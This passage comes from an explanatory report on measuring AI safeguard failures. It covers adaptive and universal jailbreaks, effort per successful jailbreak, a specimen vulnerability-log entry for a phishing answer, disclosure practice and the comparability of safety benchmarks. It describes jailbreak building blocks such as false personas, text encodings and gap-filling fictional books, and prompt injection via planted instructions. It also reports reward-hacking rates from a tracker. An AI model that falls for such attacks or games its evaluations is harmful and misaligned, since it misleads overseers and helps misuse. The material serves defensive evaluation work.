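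| Revised | 66%, with up to five answers | 16%, with one search of up to five rounds |

The revised set-up gave both attacks the same maximum number of answers, and the ranking reversed. But this set-up also gave the rewriting attack one starting point instead of five, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the number of answers alone. The two attacks also still differed in effort, because the rewriting attack had to call a model to produce and check its new wordings. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets and recording the number of searches, the stopping rule and the calls to other models.

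Adaptation also breaks the assumption that requests fail independently. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on many harmful requests, so one discovery can turn hundreds of refusals into failures at once. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer whose assistant refused all 500 plain requests could correctly report an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak could still get answers to most of those requests.

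Testers therefore also need to change their attacks. NIST concluded from experiments on AI agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive and that multiple attempts may give more realistic results. In these attacks, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Calculating a rate for adaptive tests as if the attempts were independent would ignore what the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

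### Cost and time to first success

A skilled attacker may break almost any system eventually, so it helps to know how much effort the first success takes. UK AISI reports that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. A test that recorded only whether a jailbreak was found would have given both models the same result.

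*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard attack success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget. The paper's alternative score deducts up to 20% from a successful attack, depending on how many extra steps it took. But combining success and effort makes the score ambiguous, because 0.8 could mean that 80% of attacks succeeded immediately or that all of them succeeded at the last possible step.

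Reporting the effort separately is clearer. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort per goal, including failed goals, divided by the attack success rate. Suppose testers allow 50 tries at each of 100 goals. They break 20 goals after 20 tries each and use all 50 tries on the other 80, for a total of 4,400 tries, or 220 per success. Counting only the successful goals would give 20 tries per success, which understates the effort by a factor of 11. If no attack succeeds, the measure is undefined, and the testers can report only the total effort.

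*TRACE* also divides the number of tries per success with a defence in place by the number against the undefended model. If an attacker needs two tries per success against the undefended model and 220 against the defended one, the defence has multiplied the tries needed by 110.

An average doesn't show when the successes occurred. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study, for example, how long patients live after treatment. It plots the share of all goals, including those that no strategy broke, that have been broken after the first attack strategy, the second and so on. Two systems may both end at 60%, but if one reaches that level after two strategies and the other after nine, the second is harder to break. The area under the curve summarises the difference in one number.

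An attacker who wants to reuse a jailbreak needs one that works reliably, which costs more to find than one that works once. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a field such as hacking. Its simulated attacker gives each candidate jailbreak a cheap trial and pays for a full test only if the trial looks promising.

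Time and cost also depend on luck and on who is attacking. If every try has a 2% chance of success, the first success takes 50 tries on average, but about half of attackers will need 35 or fewer, and about one in ten will succeed within five. A single team's time to first success can therefore be far from typical. Testers should report the result for every team or run and each team's previous experience with the system, because a team that broke last month's version may need only minutes to break the current one.

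## How individual vulnerabilities are logged

Every answer that testers count as a success in a rate is also a possible finding. Someone has to check it, judge its severity and track it until the developer fixes the weakness or accepts it. The invented developer recorded ten such answers in its vulnerability log without a severity rating or an owner. An expert then found usable instructions in four of them, including one that responded to a request for help with a phishing website.

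### From discovery to a confirmed finding

Testers need to save the evidence as soon as a failure occurs, because the model may refuse the same request a minute later. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms and schemes for reporting flaws in AI systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the access route (such as a website or another company's product) and the location, which affects what law applies. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. A session identifier also helps engineers find the conversation in their own records.

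Testers must keep child sexual abuse material out of the log, because possessing it can be illegal even as proof that a model produced it. They should report the case to the responsible authority without attaching the material. Only one of the 12 forms gave guidance on this.

Next, the tester repeats the request and records how often the harmful answer comes back. Unlike an ordinary software bug, which usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps, a harmful answer may come back in only some of the tries. Suppose the tester sends the phishing request in 50 new conversations and gets usable instructions in 14. The original answer doesn't belong in that count, because the tester selected it for being a failure. If all 50 had ended in refusals, the entry should still stay in the log, marked "0 of 50", because the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

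Someone then checks whether the log already contains the same weakness. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system, and suggested matching them by meaning instead of exact wording. But similar reports don't necessarily have the same cause. A programmer can often trace two crashes to the same line of code, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's answer came from its training data, its later training or its system prompt.

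Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing a distinction from software security, where one catalogue lists general types of weakness and another lists vulnerabilities in specific products. A red team can likewise log a general weakness once and attach every request that triggers it. It is practical to merge two entries when one repair would probably stop both. Only trying the repair can confirm this, so the team should keep every transcript and be able to separate the entries again.

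### Severity and notification

The log should record separately how bad an answer is and how often it appears. The severity rating should come with reasons, so a second person can challenge it. The expert might rate the phishing answer "medium" because the instructions work and the user needed no special skill to get them, but similar material is easy to find elsewhere.

Some failures do little harm to any one person but a lot across millions. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues cited subtle misinformation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) as examples. Longpre and colleagues therefore added separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

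Testers also need to find out how far the weakness extends. In the phishing case, they write 20 other requests about fraud, try each ten times, and get at least one usable answer to six of them. The developer now knows that the weakness extends beyond the original request.

The log then lists one person as responsible for the repair. If the developer built its assistant on another company's model, that company needs a report too. The report should indicate whether the failure is already public, because there is less time to fix it if someone has posted the method on social media. Experts who receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for setting priorities, yet only two of the 12 forms had a field for it.

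### Repair, retest and closure

Programmers can often fix a software bug with a small change to the code. But many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. Developers can still make an attack harder by adding filters, restricting the model's tools or monitoring accounts. The log should record which of these measures they took.

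A repair may block only the reported wording. For example, a filter that recognises the tester's request for a phishing website may miss the same request phrased differently. Testers should therefore write new versions of the request and try them on both the old and repaired systems, without showing them to the engineers who make the repair.

For the phishing finding, 18 of 40 new wordings of the request produce usable instructions at least once in ten tries on the old system. The developer's first repair, a new filter rule, stops the original request in all 50 retests, but 11 of the 40 new wordings still work. If the developer had retested only the original request, it would have closed the finding. After the second repair, retraining the model, one of the 40 still works. Testers also resend the 200 acceptable requests to check for over-refusal, which rises from 30 requests to 32.

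The number of retests should depend on how often the failure occurred before the repair. If the failure rate was 28%, as in the phishing case, and the repair did nothing, ten refusals in a row would occur only 4% of the time. If the rate was 2%, they would occur 82% of the time, and the tester would need 149 tries without a failure to be 95% confident that the repair had some effect.

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should decide whether to close the entry. If the developer accepts the remaining risk, they should label the entry "accepted risk" and record the name of the person who accepted it, the reason and a review date. Without a review date, an accepted risk can stay in the product long after the reason for accepting it no longer applies.

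A failure can return after its entry is closed, because retraining a model for one purpose can change its other behaviour, including refusals that worked in the previous version. The developer should therefore rerun the tests for closed findings on every new version. If a failure returns, reopening the old entry keeps its history in one place.

### A specimen entry

The completed entry for the phishing answer could look like this:

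| Field | Entry | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** | RT-007 | Links the failure to its repairs and retests |
| **Date** | Found 12 March; confirmed 13 March | Shows how long the weakness stayed open |
| **Target system** | Version 2.1, build of 3 March; customer system prompt; output filter on; no tools | Another build may behave differently |
| **Conditions** | One plain message in English; new conversation; default settings; ordinary account | Lets others repeat the test and see how little an attacker needs |
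| **Transcript** | In the restricted evidence store under RT-007; access for the safeguards team and auditors | Proves the failure without spreading the instructions |
| **Repeated tries** | Usable instructions in 14 of 50, first answer excluded | Separates a rare failure from a frequent one |
| **Harm category** | Fraud: phishing | Sends the entry to the right expert |
| **Severity** | Medium: the instructions work and need no skill to obtain, but similar material is easy to find | Lets others check the judgement |
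| **Breadth** | At least one usable answer to 6 of 20 other fraud requests, ten tries each | Shows whether the weakness affects one request or many |
| **Tester** | Tester C; severity rated by an outside fraud specialist | Gives engineers someone to ask |
| **Owner** | Head of safeguards | Makes one person responsible for the repair |
| **Retest, 26 March** | After a new filter rule: original request 0 of 50; new wordings 11 of 40 (18 of 40 before) | Shows that the first repair was too narrow |
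| **Retest, 11 April** | After retraining: original request 0 of 50; new wordings 1 of 40; over-refusal 32 of 200 (30 before) | Shows the remaining weakness and the cost of the repair |
| **Status** | Accepted risk, 14 April; approved by the product director because one wording in 40 still works and the harm is moderate; review at the next version | Distinguishes a complete repair from a tolerated weakness |

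### Public schemes for naming and rating flaws

The developer's log works inside the company, but other organisations can't look up an entry such as RT-007. Software security has public schemes for looking up vulnerabilities, which work well for some AI flaws but badly for refusal failures.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of numbered software vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers and publish the records under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*.

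Some AI flaws fit this system. For example, CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, displays the record of a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model receives. The record lists the type of weakness and the affected versions, among them every version from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. Customers can check whether their version is affected and update it if so.

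The phishing finding would probably not get a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs people to other channels for them. It also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers. An AI working group that presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) argued that most issues arise in the applications built on AI models, not in the models. NVIDIA similarly argues that when an attack extracts training data, the model is behaving as expected and the remedy belongs in the system around it.

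This rule makes sense for a catalogue that helps people find out whether their software needs an update, but it leaves two companies with no shared number for the same jailbreak. The rule is harder to justify for models that people download and run themselves, because they can check which version they have and replace it.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. It measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. When an AI assistant explains phishing, it doesn't leak data, alter files or stop working, so an assessor would probably score the finding zero.

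OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is adapting CVSS to AI agents. As Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reports, the project released version 0.8 of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System in March 2026. The formula starts with the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

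A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 in an agent with *F* = 6.5 would score 7.1 if someone has demonstrated it and the mitigations are weak, which moves it from low to high severity. In such cases, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its tools, because fixing the technical flaw would barely reduce the risk.

The formula is much less useful for the phishing finding. The invented assistant has no tools and can't act on its own, so *F* might be 2. With a CVSS score of zero and weak mitigations, the result is 1.9, or low severity. Instructions for a nerve agent would get the same score, because none of the ten factors covers the content of the answer. OWASP designed the system for security risks in agents, so this is more a limit of its scope than an error.

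The mitigation factor is harder to defend because strong mitigations cap the score at 6.7, so even the worst flaw would count as medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of tactics that attackers use against AI systems, with a form for reporting incidents. The form has 53 fields, the most of any of the 12 forms Longpre and colleagues compared. The form suits attacks with a recognisable technique, but the phishing answer followed a plain request. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of vulnerabilities and hazards in any company's system and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. AVID publishes the reports, but Longpre and colleagues found no process for sharing them with the affected companies, so it seems better suited to failures that are already fixed or public.

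FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues designed, most closely resembles the specimen entry. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require that anyone was harmed, so the phishing answer qualifies.

The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, covering details such as severity, steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence and plans for publication. Reporters can download the completed report or send it to several developers and databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, so a developer still needs its own log to track each flaw's owner, repairs and retests. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers who reported real flaws, but they haven't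 yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

| Scheme | What it could record about RT-007 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Probably nothing, since the failure is in the model's behaviour | In use; draft playbook for AI in October 2025 |
| CVSS | Probably a severity of zero | Version 4.0 |
| OWASP's AIVSS | The assistant's autonomy, tools and memory, but not the harm in its answer | Version 0.8, March 2026 |
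| MITRE ATLAS | The system and the effects, but no attack technique | Report form available in July 2025 |
| AVID | A public description with a broad category | Report form available in July 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | Most of the entry, up to the first repair | Early demo, 2026 |

### Why a count of findings is not a safety score

The number of findings depends heavily on how a team keeps its log. RT-007 began with one request, and testers then found six other fraud requests and 18 new wordings that worked on the old system. One team would log these as a single weakness and another as 25 findings, although the assistant is equally safe in both cases.

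The number of vulnerabilities logged also depends on the testers' skill and time. If a company rewards managers for a short log, they have a reason to stop looking for vulnerabilities.

Software security has a similar problem. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July 2026 on vulnerabilities found with AI tools, which have greatly increased the number of reports. Participants stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk, because only a small share of published ones need urgent action. They also complained that a company may find a flaw itself and then receive duplicate reports of it from outsiders months later.

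OWASP warns against averaging severity scores because the scores only rank findings, and the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. An average can also fall when a team adds trivial findings, even though the serious ones remain.

A log is more useful for narrower questions, such as how many severe findings are still open, how long they have been open and how many came back after a repair. If its dates show that three of the four worst discoveries came in the last two days of testing, the testers probably stopped before finding everything.

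### Coordinated disclosure and what the public sees

Public records contain only some of these findings. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the developer works on a repair, and the two agree on when to publish. OpenAI's policy for security flaws follows this pattern. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the reporter to keep the details private while it works on a fix. It also keeps the report confidential, except when sharing it with relevant partners. Once there is a fix or sufficient mitigation, the two agree on a timeline for publication.

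The arrangement is harder to apply when a flaw cannot be fully fixed. Sinha and colleagues expect that such flaws may need longer secrecy and more coordination, especially in models that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication can protect users while developers add safeguards. But if publication must wait for a complete fix, it may never happen, so the parties also need to agree on how much mitigation is enough to publish.

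Many reporters have nowhere suitable to send a finding. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of vendors had no disclosure channel. It also reports that jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time and harmful outputs 45%, compared with 90% for vulnerabilities described in traditional security terms. A tester reporting a refusal failure is therefore more likely to be turned away than one reporting an ordinary security bug. Only three of the 12 schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports, which may deter reporters who fear legal trouble or retaliation.

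A report that reaches one developer may not reach others whose models have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to notify each company separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends coordination centres that route reports by tag. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cyber security. The paper also recommends legal protection for testers who act in good faith. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, so the centres would have to control access carefully.

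The invented developer could still publish RT-007's harm category, severity, dates, retest counts and status in a layered report. It should keep the transcript and the 40 wordings private because one of those wordings still works.

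## How results can be compared with benchmarks of different scope

The invented developer wants to show that its assistant is safer than rival systems. On a public benchmark, other systems refuse 85% of harmful requests on average, while the developer's own report gives a refusal rate of 98%. The 13-point gap supports the developer's claim only if both percentages measure the same thing.

### Two conditions for a comparison

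Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which apply equally to refusal rates. The quantities must mean the same thing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each figure must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing a success rate based on 392 attempts with one based on a single attempt fails the first condition, even if the testers make no mistakes. A comparison fails the second if the judge misclassifies one system's answers more often than the other's.

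To establish what a rate means, they write out a threat model with three parts:

- the success criteria, which define the answers that count as a breach;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent and how common each kind is;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts.

Testers can't directly observe the success criteria or the distribution of goals. They use a judge in place of the criteria and a list of test requests in place of the distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

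A compliance rate can be misleading if the requests are poorly chosen, as in an older set of 160 by Junjie Chu and colleagues. They wrote ten requests for each of 16 activities that big AI companies' policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with as many as 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. For example, one in the adult category asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

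Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten "political" requests against OpenAI's usage policy, which banned campaigning, lobbying and the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two. Several requests only ask whether the model is able or willing to do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, and a model that answers with general steps hasn't lobbied anyone. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading. Such a list also rewards over-refusal, because a system that declines to discuss dating apps gets a better score.

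Comparing categories within one test can be just as misleading. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests across categories, so a system may face easy requests on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. The comparison would make sense if the testers drew both sets from what users actually ask, because the two rates would then measure how often the system fails on each subject in practice.

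Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, but this refusal rate doesn't measure how often they refuse harmful requests.

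Two tests can use different procedures and still be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different procedures in English and French but can use one definition for both.

### How scope differs

Two tests can differ in the harms they cover, the policy they apply, the language, the length of the conversation, whether the model chats or acts as an agent, the safeguards around the model, the number of attempts, the judge and the date. Any one of these differences can change a rate by more than the gap between two competing systems.

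The choice of harms matters because developers protect some areas much better than others. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A benchmark limited to biological weapons and one that covers every kind of harm could therefore produce very different results for the same system. Companies' policies also differ, so a request for a campaign leaflet may break one company's rules but be allowed under another's.

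Longer conversations can change which system looks safer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models for Cisco with single messages and with multi-turn conversations. The models' safety rankings differed between the two methods.

Anthropic's prompt injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single quoted rate reflects a choice of test conditions. VentureBeat reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

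Rates from different companies are even harder to compare. In another article, VentureBeat contrasts two published results on prompt injection. One is a robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks on one type of connection. The other is an attack success rate of 31.5% across 129 browser environments, with an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. Because the tests differ so much, the more than eightfold gap between 31.5% and 3.7% (one minus 0.963) doesn't show that the first system is that much safer.

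Even a single event can produce figures that look contradictory. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both a 100% attack success rate and a 4% violation rate (one in every 25 chats) from the same public contest. The first is presumably the share of targets that someone eventually broke, and the second is the rate per conversation.

Wan and colleagues scored one set of answers with eight judges and found that the choice of judge alone can change a rate severalfold. The date matters because safeguards can improve quickly. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in jailbreaking time between two models six months apart. A developer can also change the filters around a hosted model without changing the model's name, so a report should give the test date as well as the version.

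### What public benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks of 2024 were meant to get everyone to test in the same way. HarmBench ran many attacks on many models with a shared set of harmful requests. It also fixed the length of the answers, because longer answers had led to lower attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused the drop, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. JailbreakBench standardised more of the set-up, including what the attacker knows about the model. SORRY-Bench concentrated on refusals and divided unsafe requests into dozens of narrow topics. All three are now mainly of historical interest, because their requests have been public for more than two years and the models they first ranked are obsolete.

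MLCommons' AILuminate grades a system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. A grade is easier for a customer to use than a percentage, but it hides differences within each step. AILuminate used single messages, so it gave little information about long conversations. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* later introduced version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, whose main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's results on plain prompts and its results under attack. Version 1.0 followed in 2026. Reports need to show the gap beside the two results it comes from, because a system that does badly on plain prompts has less room to get worse and can have a small gap.

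Scale AI gives each model two scores on its FORTRESS leaderboard, one for potentially harmful answers and one for refusing harmless requests. It ranks models by the harm score, but the second score shows when a model does well on the first only by refusing too much.

Benchmarks for agents usually test prompt injection, and their results vary widely. The cybersecurity company Alice tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them (Cohen and Segal, 2026, *ENT-IPI Bench*). In a competition run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, but success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% (Dziemian, 2026). These results are compatible, because a scenario with a well-chosen attack is a harder test than the average attempt in a contest, where many entries are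 failed experiments.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimal standard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* counts universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The testers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as a false persona, a text encoding or a fictional technical book with gaps for the model to fill. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

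Of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of its 500 expert attacks, 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. None worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are meaningful only in relation to the 1,500 attacks tried, so they aren't comparable with another team's number of universal jailbreaks.

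The leaderboard also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which is about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) says the cost is probably more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. This lower bound depends on both the models' strength and the amount of testing, since a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

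The comparison meets the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions fairly well, because all four models faced the same attacks, requests and judge. The settings differed slightly, since FAR.AI first screened Claude and GPT at medium reasoning effort and the other two models at high. More reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so this difference didn't give Claude and GPT an advantage.

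The judge's accuracy is more doubtful. FAR.AI compared it with human labels on 600 answers, but these came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models that are not among the four in the headline result. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real breaches, including 33% of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses were evidently uneven, because FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. Even so, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of an improvement in biology than it appears. Judging errors are much less likely to explain the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

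FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. Under this standard, a model should resist known or easily found combinations of common jailbreaks in the five fields, using defences that other developers have already described and deployed. Failing shows that attackers can break the model in ways its developer could have prevented, but passing is much weaker evidence of security, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers and FAR.AI tested only chat, without tools. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Davies reported that experts had broken every system UK AISI tested, which is a good reason not to read FAR.AI's zeros as proof of security.

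### Gray Swan's tracker and the problem of one ranking

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Most of its 17 benchmarks cover problems that FAR.AI did not measure. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these problems include prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task.

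| Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks (FAR.AI, July) | Prompt injection within 15 attacks (Gray Swan, December) | Reward hacking (Gray Swan, December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon); 2.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 448 (Grok 4.5) | No figure reported | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Anthropic | 0 (Claude Fable 5) | Close behind Google | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
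| OpenAI | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No figure reported | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Nvidia | Not tested | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | Among the worst; no figure reported |

The combined totals in the FAR.AI column are from its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google was second worst of the four developers on universal jailbreaks, best on prompt injection and far behind on reward hacking. Google could truthfully advertise its prompt injection result, while a competitor could do the same with either of Google's other two results.

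The table can't show whether Google improved between July and December, because none of the model versions in the first column appears in the other two. Even within the tracker, Google's prompt injection and reward hacking figures are for different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a faster, cheaper line than Gemini 4 Argon, so its 62.8% may be a poor guide to Argon's performance. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third, which doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because F5 Labs tested a later version with different attacks.

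The tracker's large differences are more reliable than its small ones because it measured reward hacking in only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between OpenAI's 0.8% and Anthropic's 4.1%, but not for a score of 62.8%.

Press reports also left out details needed to interpret the figures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* explains that the prompt injection figures cover 15 different attacks, whereas Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* just calls them attack success rates. If the attacks were equally strong and independent, Gemini's 2.3% over 15 attacks would be about 0.15% per attack. A reader who compared Fakti's figure with a single-attempt rate from another benchmark would then think Gemini was about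 15 times as vulnerable as it was.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers private red teaming and safety training, and the company built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor results suggest that the partnership didn't get it a good score, though it could have had subtler effects, such as influencing which problems the benchmarks cover.

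### Comparing 98% with 85%

Suppose the benchmark that interests the invented developer has 1,200 requests, and that its organisers tested five other systems.

| | The developer's test | The benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms** | Six types | Twelve types |
| **Policy** | The developer's own | The benchmark's own |
| **Language** | English | English, Spanish and Hindi |
| **Conversation** | One plain message | Up to five messages, half of them with jailbreaks |
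| **Chat or agent** | Chat, no tools | Chat, no tools |
| **System** | Model, system prompt and output filter | Model alone |
| **Attempts** | One | Ten; a request counts as refused only if all ten fail |
| **Judge** | Language model, never compared with people | Another language model, checked against people |
| **Date** | March | The previous September |
| **Result** | 98% | 85% on average |

Only one of the nine conditions is the same. The difference in the number of attempts alone could remove the developer's lead. If the assistant's failures are spread evenly over the requests, a refusal rate of 98% with one attempt per request becomes about 82% with ten, which is below the benchmark's average. If the same ten requests always fail, the rate stays at 98%. The other differences could raise or lower the result, and nobody can calculate their combined effect from the published percentages.

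The developer can therefore state that "an automated judge marked 490 of 500 answers to plain English requests as refusals, with one attempt each", and that it has not run the benchmark, but it can't claim that its assistant is "13 points safer than the average system". It should leave out the 85%, because readers will compare two percentages on the same page despite any footnote.

A fair comparison requires rerunning the benchmark. The developer, or preferably the benchmark's organisers, should send all 1,200 requests to the current assistant under the benchmark's rules, with the assistant's output filter off. They should test current versions of the other five systems in the same week, since the old results are from September. People who don't know which system wrote which answer should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for every system. The organisers should keep the results for each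 request and send every system a set of acceptable requests to measure over-refusal.

Suppose the assistant now refuses 83% of the 1,200 requests with its filter off, and the other systems still average 85%. The 95% interval for the assistant runs from about 81% to 85%, so the rerun gives no good evidence that it is better or worse than average on requests of this kind. With its filter on, the assistant refuses 90%. This figure is useful to customers, but the developer can compare it with the other systems' results only if the organisers also test those systems with the safeguards their customers get.

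An average can also mislead, so the developer should report every system's score. If the five other systems score 97%, 96%, 95%, 94% and 43%, they average 85%. An assistant that scores 90% on the same terms beats that average but does worse than four of the five.

Running the five other systems on the developer's own 500 requests would also help. If all five refuse about 98% of them, the original result mainly shows that the requests were easy.

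### Contamination, saturation and selective choice

Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that runs a benchmark on one version of a system and unknowingly trains the next version on the benchmark. The test procedure is the same both times, but the two scores don't measure the same thing.

In a refusal test, contamination can be hard to tell from real safety improvements. Training a model to refuse every request in HarmBench removes some real weaknesses, even though it makes the score unreliable. Developers also patch widely shared jailbreaks, so FAR.AI rewrote most of the ones it collected. Scale AI keeps some FORTRESS prompts private. If an assistant refuses 97% of a benchmark's published requests but 86% of hidden ones of the same kind and difficulty, the 86% is the more reliable figure.

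A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so well that it can't separate them. FAR.AI's leaderboard was saturated from the start. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two earlier models from the same companies all had zero universal jailbreaks, so the count doesn't show which of the four is strongest or whether the newer models improved on the older ones.

Harder attacks can make differences between models visible again. NIST values red-teaming competitions partly because strong models increasingly resist the fixed attacks in benchmarks. Its analysis of one competition found that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Organisers who want a lasting shared set of attacks should therefore collect them from attempts on the most robust models, though they will still have to replace the attacks regularly.

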